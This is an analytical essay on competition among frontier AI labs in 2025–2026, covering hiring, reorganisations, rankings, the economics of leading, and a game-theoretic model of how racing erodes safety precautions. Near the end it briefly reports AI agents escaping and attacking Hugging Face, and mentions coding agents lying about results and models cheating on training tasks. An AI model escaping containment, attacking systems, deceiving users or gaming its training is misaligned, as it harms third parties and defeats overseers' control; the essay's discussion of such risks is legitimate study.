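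The breakdown does help explain how a lab can neglect a whole field without deciding to. Suppose its managers divide $4.5 billion among 450 experiments at $10 million each. They turn down a coding experiment in March because the search team has an urgent request, and another in May because a chat model is nearly ready. Each choice is reasonable, but by the time the final run begins, nobody has found out how to make the model good at coding, and giving that run more chips won't make up for the missing research.

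### What the labs are hiring for

Job advertisements show which staff a lab expects to need next. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, counted open positions in early March 2026. Sales and related jobs were the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. In a year, their share of openings had grown from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

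OpenAI had 21 openings for work on its own chips, which were 3% of its total, so it must have been advertising about 700 jobs. Roughly 200 of those would have been in sales and 50 in research. Many of the sales jobs were technical. People who help customers use AI accounted for 17% of all openings, up from 11% a year before. OpenAI was also advertising 15 jobs on a consumer device and seven in robotics, while Anthropic seemed to be concentrating on its existing products.

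Job openings show whom a company wants to add, so they don't establish that either lab cares four times as much about sales as about research. A young company with a research staff and fast-growing revenue has to build a sales force from a small base. One advertisement can lead to ten hires or none, and labs probably recruit many of their best-known researchers by calling them. DeepMind's openings are weak evidence about sales because Google already has people to sell Gemini.

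Still, most of the people these two labs were trying to hire would not be working directly on the next model. Hiring them is consistent with pursuing the frontier if they bring in more money for compute than they cost. But it also changes who takes part in a lab's internal discussions. When thousands of employees talk to customers, missing features will come up more often than experiments that might produce results in three years.

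### Google's lost year in coding

A DeepMind engineer told Nolan that in the summer of 2025 Google was focused on protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Its rivals were working harder on coding and agents. This did not seem to hurt Google at first, since Gemini 3 beat its competitors that November. But coding and agent abilities soon became useful to people who don't write software. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, uses the technology behind the company's coding agent to organise files and draft documents.

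The engineer said that a company needs months to notice such a shift, and that the problem then "also becomes political". By April 2026, Sergey Brin was pressing Gemini's staff to catch up. In May, Google introduced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and Nolan counts three missed deadlines in all. Cai reports that Google delayed the model after internal tests showed it still trailed in areas such as coding.

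This history doesn't clearly support either side of the argument about a single goal. Google's managers could have put the frontier above everything else and still spent the summer on chat, because chat was part of the frontier and was where the public compared Google with OpenAI in 2025. Someone who wants the frontier to come first can say that Google lost its place because it was protecting search, but its managers needed a better guess about which ability would matter a year later.

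Distance made it harder to correct the mistake. Google had merged its two main AI labs in 2023, but many of the researchers remained split between London and California. The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), a Bloomberg report, cites people who said the distance complicated decisions and frustrated staff on both continents. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who leads an important part of the coding work, both moved to Google's headquarters in Mountain View.

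### What changed in August

On 5 August 2026, Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside developers. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and kept Isomorphic Labs. In the messages Google published, Pichai wrote that the changes would let the company stay focused on the frontier and shape the future of AGI and science. He and Hassabis described the new role as advisory and strategic, and neither mentioned a DeepMind research team that would report to Hassabis.

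The next day, according to two of Cai's sources, staff learned that several non-technical teams would move out of DeepMind and into Google's corporate structure. DeepMind had once encouraged employees to pursue side projects, but at this meeting they were told they had to regain the lead in models. Senior leaders in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their dispute with DeepMind over chips, one source said.

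Much of what reporters learned came from anonymous employees, and Google disputed some of it. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee, and presented their complaints to Google.

| What employees told Fortune | What a Google spokesperson replied |
|---|---|
| Power was moving from London to Mountain View, and DeepMind was losing its independence. | Google disputed this. Much of DeepMind's leadership would stay in London, and DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. |
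| Google had failed to give coding enough priority. | Google needed to improve in coding and agents, and its teams were focused on that. |
| People were leaving because Google was behind, or for shares in labs about to go public. | Talent moves regularly between technology companies. |
| Long hours were burning people out. | The field is intensely competitive, and some researchers had said publicly that they were excited about their work. |
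| Hassabis was rarely seen around the Gemini team. | He was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited Mountain View. |

Google conceded the point about coding, so the employees' account of it is probably right. Its answer about burnout doesn't contradict them, since people can be excited and exhausted at once. On the move to California, the spokesperson was right that many leaders remain in London, but the people who now make most of the decisions about Gemini are not based there. Employees who talk to reporters in a bad month are more likely than others to be unhappy, so we can't tell from four of them how common burnout was.

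### Did the goal cause Google's reorganisation?

Brin's campaign and Pichai's wish to catch up came before the reorganisation, and Cai concluded from seven interviews that the changes were tied to Google's effort to lead in models. Kavukcuoglu said a month after he took over that nothing matters except the frontier, so that remark can't have caused the reorganisation.

But much of what Pichai announced had already happened. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing the development of Google's models for more than a year. Two said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting the project in 2023. The Next Web's *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* gives two explanations for why Hassabis gave up the rest of his duties. In Google's version, he chose to concentrate on the science he loves. People close to DeepMind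 suspect that Kavukcuoglu outmanoeuvred him, which the site calls informed speculation. In either case, the goal of catching up would have been a convenient public justification for a change that people wanted for other reasons.

Google's later improvement came too soon after the reorganisation to settle the matter. Four weeks after the change, Gemini 3.8 Flash matched one of Anthropic's best models on a demanding coding test. A lab can't plan, train and test a model from the beginning in four weeks, and Google was already training Gemini 4 when Kavukcuoglu took over. Most of the decisions that helped Google recover must date from the spring, when Brin was pushing for them and Hassabis still had the top job.

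So the goal probably did cause Google to move chips and engineers to coding. About nine months passed between the summer when Google neglected coding and Brin's April campaign, and it took another five months for the change to show in a released model. The August reorganisation mostly confirmed who was already in charge, but it may matter later, because a single manager in California can settle the next dispute over chips faster than two groups on different continents.

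### Why people left

The reorganisation also led people to leave, though some departures around that time had other causes. Noam Shazeer and John Jumper had left in June. Jeff Dean's departure became public within minutes of Hassabis's change of job, but a Google spokesperson told Axios that the two were unconnected. By then Kavukcuoglu was the only one of Gemini's leaders still at the company.

Some researchers were frustrated at being behind. Others wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before those companies went public. If a lab's value triples after a researcher joins, a $10 million share grant becomes worth $30 million. Alphabet is already one of the largest companies in the world, so its shares are much less likely to triple in a year or two, and Google would have to offer a far bigger grant to match the potential gain.

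David Silver, a distinguished researcher in London, left DeepMind. The startup he founded, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned in June because Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees signed a letter against that agreement, and some London staff started a campaign for a union.

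Better models might have kept the people who were tired of losing. They would not have helped Turner, and longer hours spent pursuing them would have made things worse for the engineer who told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time". Brin had recommended 60 hours in 2025. The same engineer said that constant crunch time doesn't usually work well. A company can probably ask for 60-hour weeks for a month before a launch, but a company racing for rank always has another launch to prepare for.

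### Meta starts a new lab

Meta moved people more abruptly than Google did. After Llama 4 disappointed Zuckerberg in April 2025, he created Meta Superintelligence Labs at the end of June and put Alexandr Wang in charge. Wang had run Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and Meta had just paid about $14 billion for 49% of it.

The new organisation took in FAIR, the research group Yann LeCun had founded in 2013, which had published most of its work openly. In August, Meta divided the organisation into four parts: FAIR, a product group, an infrastructure group and a small new team to build frontier models. In October it cut about 600 jobs from the first three and none from the new team. Wang told staff that a smaller organisation would need fewer conversations to make a decision. In November, LeCun announced that he was leaving.

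Meta had spent the summer offering some researchers extraordinary pay, and it kept recruiting for the frontier team while it cut the others, so it was not short of money for researchers. If Wang's explanation was sincere, the cuts were meant to speed up decisions, and small teams do decide faster. But researchers at FAIR could also work for years on ideas that Meta's managers did not believe in, which is hard to do when they have to justify their projects to a manager racing for the frontier.

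Meta moved its computing power less completely than its people. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's superintelligence lab had about 57% as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025, although Meta owns an enormous stock of chips. Zuckerberg could replace the leaders of Meta's AI research in a summer, but he could not give the lab all the chips, because the business that funded it also needed some of them for advertising and for choosing what Meta's billions of users see.

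The new lab released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about nine months after Zuckerberg created the lab. Nolan reports that by early August, a Meta model ranked ahead of Google's strongest released model on the Artificial Analysis index. Meta was still well behind Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. Nobody can tell how Meta would have done if it had kept the 600 people, or if it had put the new researchers in the old groups.

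The goal seems to have caused only part of this. Zuckerberg published his letter about personal superintelligence a month after he created the lab, so he was explaining a decision he had already made. His older wish to lead does seem to have been a cause, because Llama 4 would have been a much smaller failure for a company content to follow. The goal also explains which jobs Meta protected in October better than it explains why Meta had to cut any. A company that hires as fast as Meta did that summer ends up with teams that duplicate one another, and it might have trimmed them whatever its goal was.

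### OpenAI's "code red"

Companies sometimes declare a "code red" when they want everyone to drop other work for a few weeks without a reorganisation. Google declared one in late 2022, when ChatGPT seemed to threaten its search business. Sam Altman did the same at OpenAI three years later, when Gemini 3 was threatening ChatGPT.

Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* summarises the Wall Street Journal's reports on the memo. Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT and accept delays to other projects, including advertising and a personal assistant. The Journal suggested that OpenAI might also have to pause its Sora video generator and even its pursuit of AGI. Altman wanted the company to make "better use of user signals", which means learning more from users' reactions to answers and relying less on professionals' evaluations.

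This was partly a case of a product taking priority over long-term research. But Altman also wrote that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena", the leaderboard where Meta had sought a high ranking with Llama 4. He saw the product and the ranking as closely connected. Weeks spent making ChatGPT friendlier are progress towards the frontier for a lab that defines it by what ordinary users like, but a detour for one that defines it by scientific ability.

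OpenAI also had a financial reason to protect ChatGPT. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development (财联社, 2026, *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*). Investors covered much of the gap because they expected OpenAI to win. If users had started to leave for Gemini, those investors might have become less willing to cover its losses, and OpenAI would have had less to spend on any kind of research. Even a lab pursuing only the frontier could have made Altman's choice for that reason.

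The talk of pausing AGI was probably exaggerated, or the pause was short. OpenAI planned to triple its compute budget in 2026, and in October it published hundreds of mathematical results from an unreleased model. It would not have had that model if it had given up long-term research for its chatbot.

Unlike Google's reorganisation, the code red was a direct effect of the goal. A rival took the lead, and within weeks Altman told staff to stop certain work. The code red was also easier to reverse, and OpenAI reversed only part of it. The delay to advertising ended in less than two months, when OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would begin testing advertisements in ChatGPT. 财联社 lists Sora among several costly side projects that OpenAI shelved soon after Altman's call to focus.

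## Whether leading pays, and how long a lead lasts

OpenAI interrupted its other work in late 2025 because Gemini 3 had overtaken its models. Google then lost the lead and spent most of 2026 behind. It published results every quarter, so we can compare how its business did with and without the best model.

### From first to tenth and back

Google took first place with Gemini 3 in November 2025 and again with Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in February 2026. It then went eight months without a top-ranked model, according to *구글 '제미나이4 카본', 프런티어 AI 1위…오픈AI·앤트로픽 제쳐* (박, 2026). Google had neglected coding, and in August Axios' *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* described it as still trailing Anthropic and OpenAI. Micah Hill-Smith, chief executive of Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's strongest released model was also behind models from xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs. By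 early September it ranked tenth.

On 30 September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the first version of Google's Gemini 4 53 points, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. That score put Google back among the top three labs. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the leader in February, scored 30 on the same scale. A lab that had stopped work in February would have been at least 23 points behind the leaders seven months later.

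In late October, Artificial Analysis introduced a harder version of its index. Claude Opus 5.5 led it for one day with 58 points, until Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which scored 59 (凤凰网's *Gemini 4 Carbon正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一*, 2026). Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) found that Carbon came first in four of the nine tests, but not in coding or knowledge work. Only selected users could use Carbon. By 18 November, Google had released Neon, which scored one point more than Carbon but came third, behind new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Google had taken eight months to regain first place and held it for three weeks at most.

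### What the lost months cost Google

Google's business grew quickly throughout. The usage figures below come from *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). The search figures up to June come from Pichai's remarks to investors in *Q4 earnings call*, *Q1 2026 earnings call* and *Q2 2026 earnings call*, and the last search figure comes from *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (Gerut, 2026).

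| Quarter | Google's rank | Gemini app users a month | Tokens a minute for outside developers | Growth in search revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul–Sep 2025 | before Gemini 3 | 650 million | 7 billion | – |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | first in November | over 750 million | over 10 billion | 17% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | first in February | not stated | 16 billion | 19% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | behind | 950 million | 22 billion | 17% |
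| Jul–Sep 2026 | behind, tenth in early September | over 1 billion | nearly 32 billion | 12% |

Google's cloud division did even better. In the third quarter of 2025, just before Gemini 3, its revenue was $15.2 billion, up 34% in a year (PYMNTS's *Pichai Says Gemini App Has 650 Million Downloads*). Annual growth reached 82% in the second quarter of 2026 and 103% in the third, when revenue was $30.7 billion. Its operating income roughly tripled over the same year, to $11.12 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its backlog of work ordered but not yet delivered rose from the $155 billion reported in autumn 2025 to $514 billion by July 2026.

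So Google grew faster while it was behind than when it led. But falling behind may still have cost it something, for three reasons.

Cloud revenue partly measures demand for computing power, regardless of whose model runs on it. Pichai named Ineffable Intelligence, the startup David Silver founded after he left DeepMind, as a customer for Google's infrastructure. Google could therefore earn money from other labs even if their models were better than its own.

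Google was also short of chips. If a company can sell all the computing power it has, a customer who leaves for Claude makes room for another, and revenue hardly changes. The company is more likely to lose revenue through lower prices. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at 75 cents per million input tokens, and Neon in November at $3. A larger model costs more to run, so the difference isn't all profit, but a lab with only small, cheap models can't charge more to the customers who would pay it.

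Customers may also react slowly. Comscore, which measures online audiences, estimated that Gemini's share of the prompts Americans typed into seven AI assistants rose from 17% in January 2026 to 30% in June, according to Rijo. People may have been responding to the praise Gemini 3 won the previous winter. If so, the effects of the bad summer would appear later. One possible sign is that the Gemini app added only about 50 million users between July and September, after adding about 100 million a quarter in the first half of 2026.

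If weaker models caused all of that slowdown, they reduced the app's growth by about 50 million users in a quarter. That estimate is probably too high, because an app with a billion users has fewer people left to attract. It is also imprecise, because Google rounds its figures. Google took its better models away from free users on 9 October, after the quarter had ended. It doesn't publish the app's revenue, so we can't convert the lost growth into dollars.

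Growth in search revenue also slowed, from 19% to 12%. Analysts had expected 15%, a difference of about $1.7 billion in one quarter. Pichai said that the number of searches was growing faster than at any time in five years, so people do not seem to have been leaving Google for other companies' chatbots, as some investors had feared. Google was also adding AI features to search before working out how to earn money from them.

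### The day after Google took the lead

Google announced Carbon on 28 October, the day Alphabet reported its results. The next day Alphabet's shares fell 12.6%, their worst day since they began trading more than 20 years ago (Fortune's *Alphabet’s stock has worst day in over 20 years*, 2026). Miller (2026), in *Google parent Alphabet suffers nearly $500B Wall Street wipeout*, puts the loss at almost $500 billion.

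Investors were reacting to slower growth and to spending. Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the quarter, more than double the year before. This exceeded the cash from its operations, leaving free cash flow of minus $9.1 billion. Gerut reports that Alphabet had raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, and that it expected capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. The technology analyst Luke Lango thought demand was strong and called this "a 'how do we pay for it' problem".

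We can't conclude from the fall that investors thought the lead was worthless. The fall would have been the same if they had added $50 billion for Carbon and subtracted $550 billion for the disappointing results. Much of the spending also pays for data centres that serve cloud customers, and Google would need those data centres even if its model were weaker.

David Wagner, a fund manager at Aptus Capital Advisors, said that people had recently seen Alphabet as behind in AI, but that the quarter made "a real case that it can start taking the lead from Microsoft" (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Microsoft had no model near the top of the rankings, so Wagner was evidently judging the race by cloud sales, which suggests that other investors were watching them too.

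### Companies that live on their models

Hill-Smith had predicted something like this in August, when Google's position was at its worst. He told Nolan that Google could do very well in AI without a leading model, because it also owns chips, data centres, a cloud business and popular products. For OpenAI and Anthropic, he said, "it's pretty existential for them to win there".

Their accounts support him. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $67 billion, and almost all of it depends on Claude. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) attributes Anthropic's growth to coding and agents. If a poor model drove away a fifth of Anthropic's customers, the company would lose about $1.1 billion a month, and with it a fifth of the money it needs for its next model. The same loss would be less than 3% of Alphabet's revenue.

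OpenAI is in a weaker position than Anthropic in one respect, because its losses mean it has to satisfy investors as well as customers. It took in $13 billion in 2025, far less than it spent, and was projecting a further loss of $14 billion for 2026, according to Axios. A fall in the rankings could alarm both investors and customers.

But a better model ranking didn't protect OpenAI's share of consumers. Comscore estimates that ChatGPT's share of American prompts fell from 70% to 50% between January and June 2026, while Google's models were slipping behind OpenAI's. Comscore did not publish its sample size or margins of error, though a 20-point drop is unlikely to be noise. ChatGPT may still have received more prompts if the whole market grew. People who ask a chatbot for recipes probably care less about the frontier than programmers do, and many of them already use Google's other products.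 Hill-Smith's word "existential" therefore fits Anthropic, which sells mostly to businesses and programmers, better than it fits OpenAI's consumer business.

OpenAI began as a consumer company and came late to selling to businesses, yet it soon competed seriously with Anthropic there. The investor who writes MBI Deep Dives concludes from this that a company with a frontier model can work out the rest quickly. He used to doubt that a lab could keep such an advantage, and he still thinks the payoff is speculative, but he says he would chase the frontier if he owned one of these companies outright. But an established seller can apparently do without the best model for a while, since nearly 90% of the hundred largest American companies were using Gemini Enterprise in July, when Google's models were well behind.

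### How many months separate the labs

How much a lead is worth depends on how soon others catch up. The most useful measure is a lag in time. Suppose a lab releases a model on date *D* with score *S*, and let *T* be the first date on which any rival's model scored at least *S*. The lag is

*D* − *T*.

yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this to the Artificial Analysis index in June. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51, which a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model by then, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

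This method measures a follower's lag on the day it releases a model, when the lag is shortest. If the follower releases nothing for the next four months, its lag grows from 3.4 months to 7.4 and averages 5.4. A customer who always uses the best open model is therefore further behind the frontier, on average, than the headline figure of 3.4 months.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That lag was 8 points on Epoch AI's own index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture. The UK's AI institute estimated a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight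 AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

The leading American labs are closer together than that. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Gaps of a point or two mean little, since Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, another Epoch AI analysis, had given Fable 5.1 a score of 164. It also found that Astra led in mathematics with a record 170 but trailed Fable 5.1 on software engineering, 164 to 167.

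Cost can matter more than a small gap in capability. In November, Artificial Analysis scored Neon at 59 and Fable 5.2 at 58 as coding agents, and Neon cost an average of $6.86 per task while Fable cost $15.47. A company with thousands of programming tasks might reasonably choose the model in third place overall.

### What a lead would have to earn

A rough calculation shows when it pays to be first instead of close behind. Let *N* be the number of customers who now use rival models, *s* the share who switch to the leader, *v* the monthly profit on each, and *C* the extra cost of training a model good enough to lead. Suppose that everyone who is going to switch does so on the first day of the lead, and that they stay for *L* months while it lasts and *R* months after it ends. The lab breaks even if

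*N* × *s* × *v* × (*L* + *R*) = *C*.

The following numbers are invented but roughly based on real figures. The lab has a million business customers, each spending $5,000 a month, or $60 billion a year in total, a little less than Anthropic's current revenue. It keeps 36% as profit, as Google's cloud division did in the third quarter, so *v* is $1,800. The extra cost *C* is $3 billion. Alphabet's shared spending on AI research rose by about that much in a year, to $7.7 billion a quarter, though nobody outside the company knows how much of the increase went towards its rank.

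| Share who switch | Extra profit a month | Months needed to recover $3 billion | Months needed to recover $6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $90 million | 33 | 67 |
| 10% | $180 million | 17 | 33 |
| 20% | $360 million | 8 | 17 |
| 40% | $720 million | 4 | 8 |

If customers leave as soon as a lead ends, a four-month lead is profitable only if at least 42% of customers switch to the leader. A three-week lead like Google's could not be profitable even if all of them switched. For a three-week lead to be profitable with 20% switching, those customers would have to stay for about seven and a half months after it ended.

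But customers who can easily switch to the leader, such as companies that follow Nadella's advice and make their models replaceable, can switch just as easily to the next leader. Companies that build everything around one model would stay longer, though fewer of them would have switched to the leader in the first place.

Followers also reduce *v*. Suppose a cheaper rival forces the leader to cut its price by a fifth, to $4,000 a month. The service still costs $3,200 to provide, so the profit falls from $1,800 to $800, and the lab needs 19 months instead of eight to recover its money. Such cuts are likely. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Cloutier and colleagues describe a widespread fear that good open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would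 be disastrous for the leaders' margins. They also say that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue doesn't yet show customers leaving for these models, but the quarter ended only six weeks after that article appeared.

A lab that always wants to be first has to spend again in every round. If this takes an extra $3 billion every quarter, the lab needs an extra $1 billion a month to cover it, which means permanently holding 56% of the customers who would otherwise use its rivals. If the market were ten times as large, 6% would be enough. The commercial case for being first therefore depends mostly on how much the market will grow.

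The case for staying close to the front is much stronger. A lab that is a year behind may lose most of its customers, and Anthropic has no other business to fall back on. The calculation also leaves out the researchers a leader attracts and any private use it makes of its model.

### Do leads compound?

A lab could sensibly lose money on one lead if that lead made the next one easier to win. If leads compound this way, the lag between labs should be growing in months, not only in benchmark points.

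The published figures don't show a leading lab pulling away from the others in 2026, though they are too few and too varied to rule it out. Google is a counterexample, since it went from tenth to first in eight weeks. The best evidence that a leader is pulling away is Claude Fable 5.2's record score of 174 on Epoch AI's index in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Fable 5.1 had scored 8 points lower three weeks earlier. That gain is as large as the average gap between closed and open models, and larger than the earlier trend had predicted. If another lab reaches 174 by March 2027, the lag will still be about four months. If no other lab has reached it by the summer, Anthropic may be pulling away.

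Kavukcuoglu credits recursive self-improvement for both the jump in Gemini's abilities and the faster releases. He is in a better position to know than any outsider, and he is talking about models that were new in November. But he gave no measurement, and in the same interview he offered a second explanation. He told Morris that Google had not become good overnight. It had decided what to invest in six or seven months earlier, and those investments had succeeded one by one. Both accounts can be true if people chose the projects and models helped carry them out, but then we can't tell how much of the gain came from the models.

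The pace of releases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the four versions of Gemini 4 that Google released in seven weeks were not four generations of models. Google tuned some for speed and others for deep research, and Pichai had said in July that the company had started the first stage of training. Carbon scored nine points more than Argon, but Neon scored only one point more than Carbon.

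Pichai did give one figure for how much AI speeds up Google's engineers. A team working on the Chrome browser was on track to finish a two-year reorganisation of its code in three months, eight times as fast. Training a better model also involves waiting for experiments to run. If a project needs four months of programming and eight months of experiments, programming eight times as fast cuts it from 12 months to eight and a half.

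In October, Mantell and Stewart reported on Epoch AI's test of whether models can take over whole jobs. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that the models could not yet automate that work.

That result doesn't conflict with Kavukcuoglu's account, because a model that can't replace a researcher may still save its developers months of debugging. The labs find such help worth buying, and Stewart reports that OpenAI's spending on coding agents for its own staff has risen sharply. Designing graphics is very different from training a model, so we can learn little from the test about how research would go at a lab that runs thousands of agents and has people reject the bad ideas.

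Epoch AI published the test before Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out, so it is also out of date as a guide to December's models. A more direct test would be to have each model try to invent a training method as good as one that people discovered after the model's training data ended. If the human method raised a score by 10 points and the model's method raised it by 4, the model would have achieved 40% of the gain. If the leading lab's model did much better on this test than its rivals' models, that would be a reason to expect the lab's lead to grow.

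## What the goal does to safety work

A lab has a strong reason to hurry if it expects its lead to grow or fears that a rival's lead will, and safety work is easy to cut back. Managers can test a model for two weeks instead of six, or lend the safety team's chips to the team training the flagship model, and outsiders may not notice until there is an accident. How much safety work managers will cut depends partly on how close their rivals are and how much they would mind losing to them.

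### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out this dependence for an extreme case, in which several teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest team wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

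Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. A team doesn't mind who succeeds when *e* is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows how capable the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and would then succeed with roughly that probability. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower. So the follower gains by overtaking only if

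*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which means *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore takes as many precautions as it can without tempting the follower to overtake. In equilibrium its safety is

*s* = Δ/*e*,

or 1 if Δ is greater than *e*. With a gap of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4. The follower could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but that would be worth only 0.2 to it, and so is half of the leader's 40% chance of success. It stays behind, and the leader wins with a 60% risk of disaster.

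| Leader's advantage Δ | Risk when *e* = 0.25 | Risk when *e* = 0.5 | Risk when *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

The pattern in these percentages is informative, though they shouldn't be read as forecasts. A follower with low enmity has a reason to avoid recklessness, because it would be giving up a fairly safe success by another team. A follower that cares only about its own success places no value on another team's, so it will take any risk that gives it some chance, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. A lab that cared only about rank would be worse than any team in the table. It would count finishing first as a win even if its AI then caused a disaster, so it would have no reason to take precautions.

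Kavukcuoglu states Google's goal in two ways. Being at the frontier, which several labs can do at once, corresponds to a low value of *e*, while reaching AGI first corresponds to a high one.

### A careful leader with a reckless rival

In the formula, *e* is really the follower's enmity, because the follower decides whether to overtake. A leader with goodwill can still cut its precautions because the team behind it is hostile.

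Suppose the gap is 0.2, the follower's enmity is 1 and the leader's is only 0.5. The leader ends up with a safety of 0.2 and an 80% risk of disaster, an outcome worth 0.2 to it. If the leader could commit to complete safety, the follower would overtake it with a safety of just under 0.8. That would be worth about 0.4 to the leader, because it values a rival's success at half its own. The leader would therefore do better by committing to complete safety and losing, and the risk of disaster would fall to about 20%.

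The leader needs to make a promise it can't take back, though. Otherwise, once the follower has settled on a safety level of 0.8, the leader could cut its own to 0.99 and win almost safely. The follower would expect this and cut its safety further, and the two would be back where they started. This is a good argument for a constrained objective that managers can't relax the week a rival launches. It also gives a reason for the promise in OpenAI's Charter to help a careful rival instead of competing with it, although the follower in this example is not especially careful.

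More teams also raise the risk. If two teams with an enmity of 1 draw their capabilities at random between 0 and 1, the average risk is 67%. With five teams it is 83%, because the top two are usually closer in capability. Teams take fewer risks when they know less. If neither of the two teams knew its own capability or its rival's, each would choose a safety of 0.5 and the risk would be 50%. Public rankings have the opposite effect, because every lab can see each week how close its rivals are. But Armstrong and colleagues point out that secrecy also makes it harder for teams to trust one another, and labs that want to agree on a slowdown need to know how capable the others are.

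### When safety work pays for itself

The race model assumes a single race with a single winner, and no harm until someone wins. Real labs release an AI model every few weeks, and an accident during the race can frighten a lab's customers, bring in regulators and halt its research. The race model also treats every precaution as a loss of speed, but some safety work improves the product. For example, training a coding agent not to lie about whether its program works makes it both safer and better at its job.

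We can add this to the model. Let *b* be the share of the cost of safety that a team gets back as capability, so that its speed is *c* − (1 − *b*)*s*. The follower now gains less speed from each precaution it drops, so it has to drop more of them to overtake, and the leader can afford a safety of

*s* = Δ / ((1 − *b*)*e*).

With the same gap of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, a *b* of 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.8 and cuts the risk from 60% to 20%. When *b* is 0.6, the leader can choose complete safety.

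The answer therefore depends on the kind of safety work. When a model learns to cheat on its training tasks, the lab has paid for training that taught the wrong thing, so *b* is high for research that stops the cheating. It is low for a second team that checks the first team's results, or for a month spent looking for a fault that probably isn't there. A lab racing for rank has good reasons to do the first kind of work but will be tempted to skip the second kind, so its total safety budget is a poor guide to how careful it is. The same temptation appears in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of jobs that are only partly measurable.

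### OpenAI stops training twice

OpenAI's behaviour in the second half of 2026 is the best available test of whether a lab near the front will hold back. After its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case which work could restart. In August, OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

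One reason was the July accident, and the other was OpenAI's judgement on 7 August that its coming Astra models might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, the highest in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards on a Critical model while it is still in development, whatever the company plans to do with it. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it moved safety and alignment work into the new secure environments first. For those weeks, at least, safety researchers had priority for chips. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also described a shift of resources towards safety.

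OpenAI kept selling models despite this. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra came out in early September and two smaller models followed later that month.

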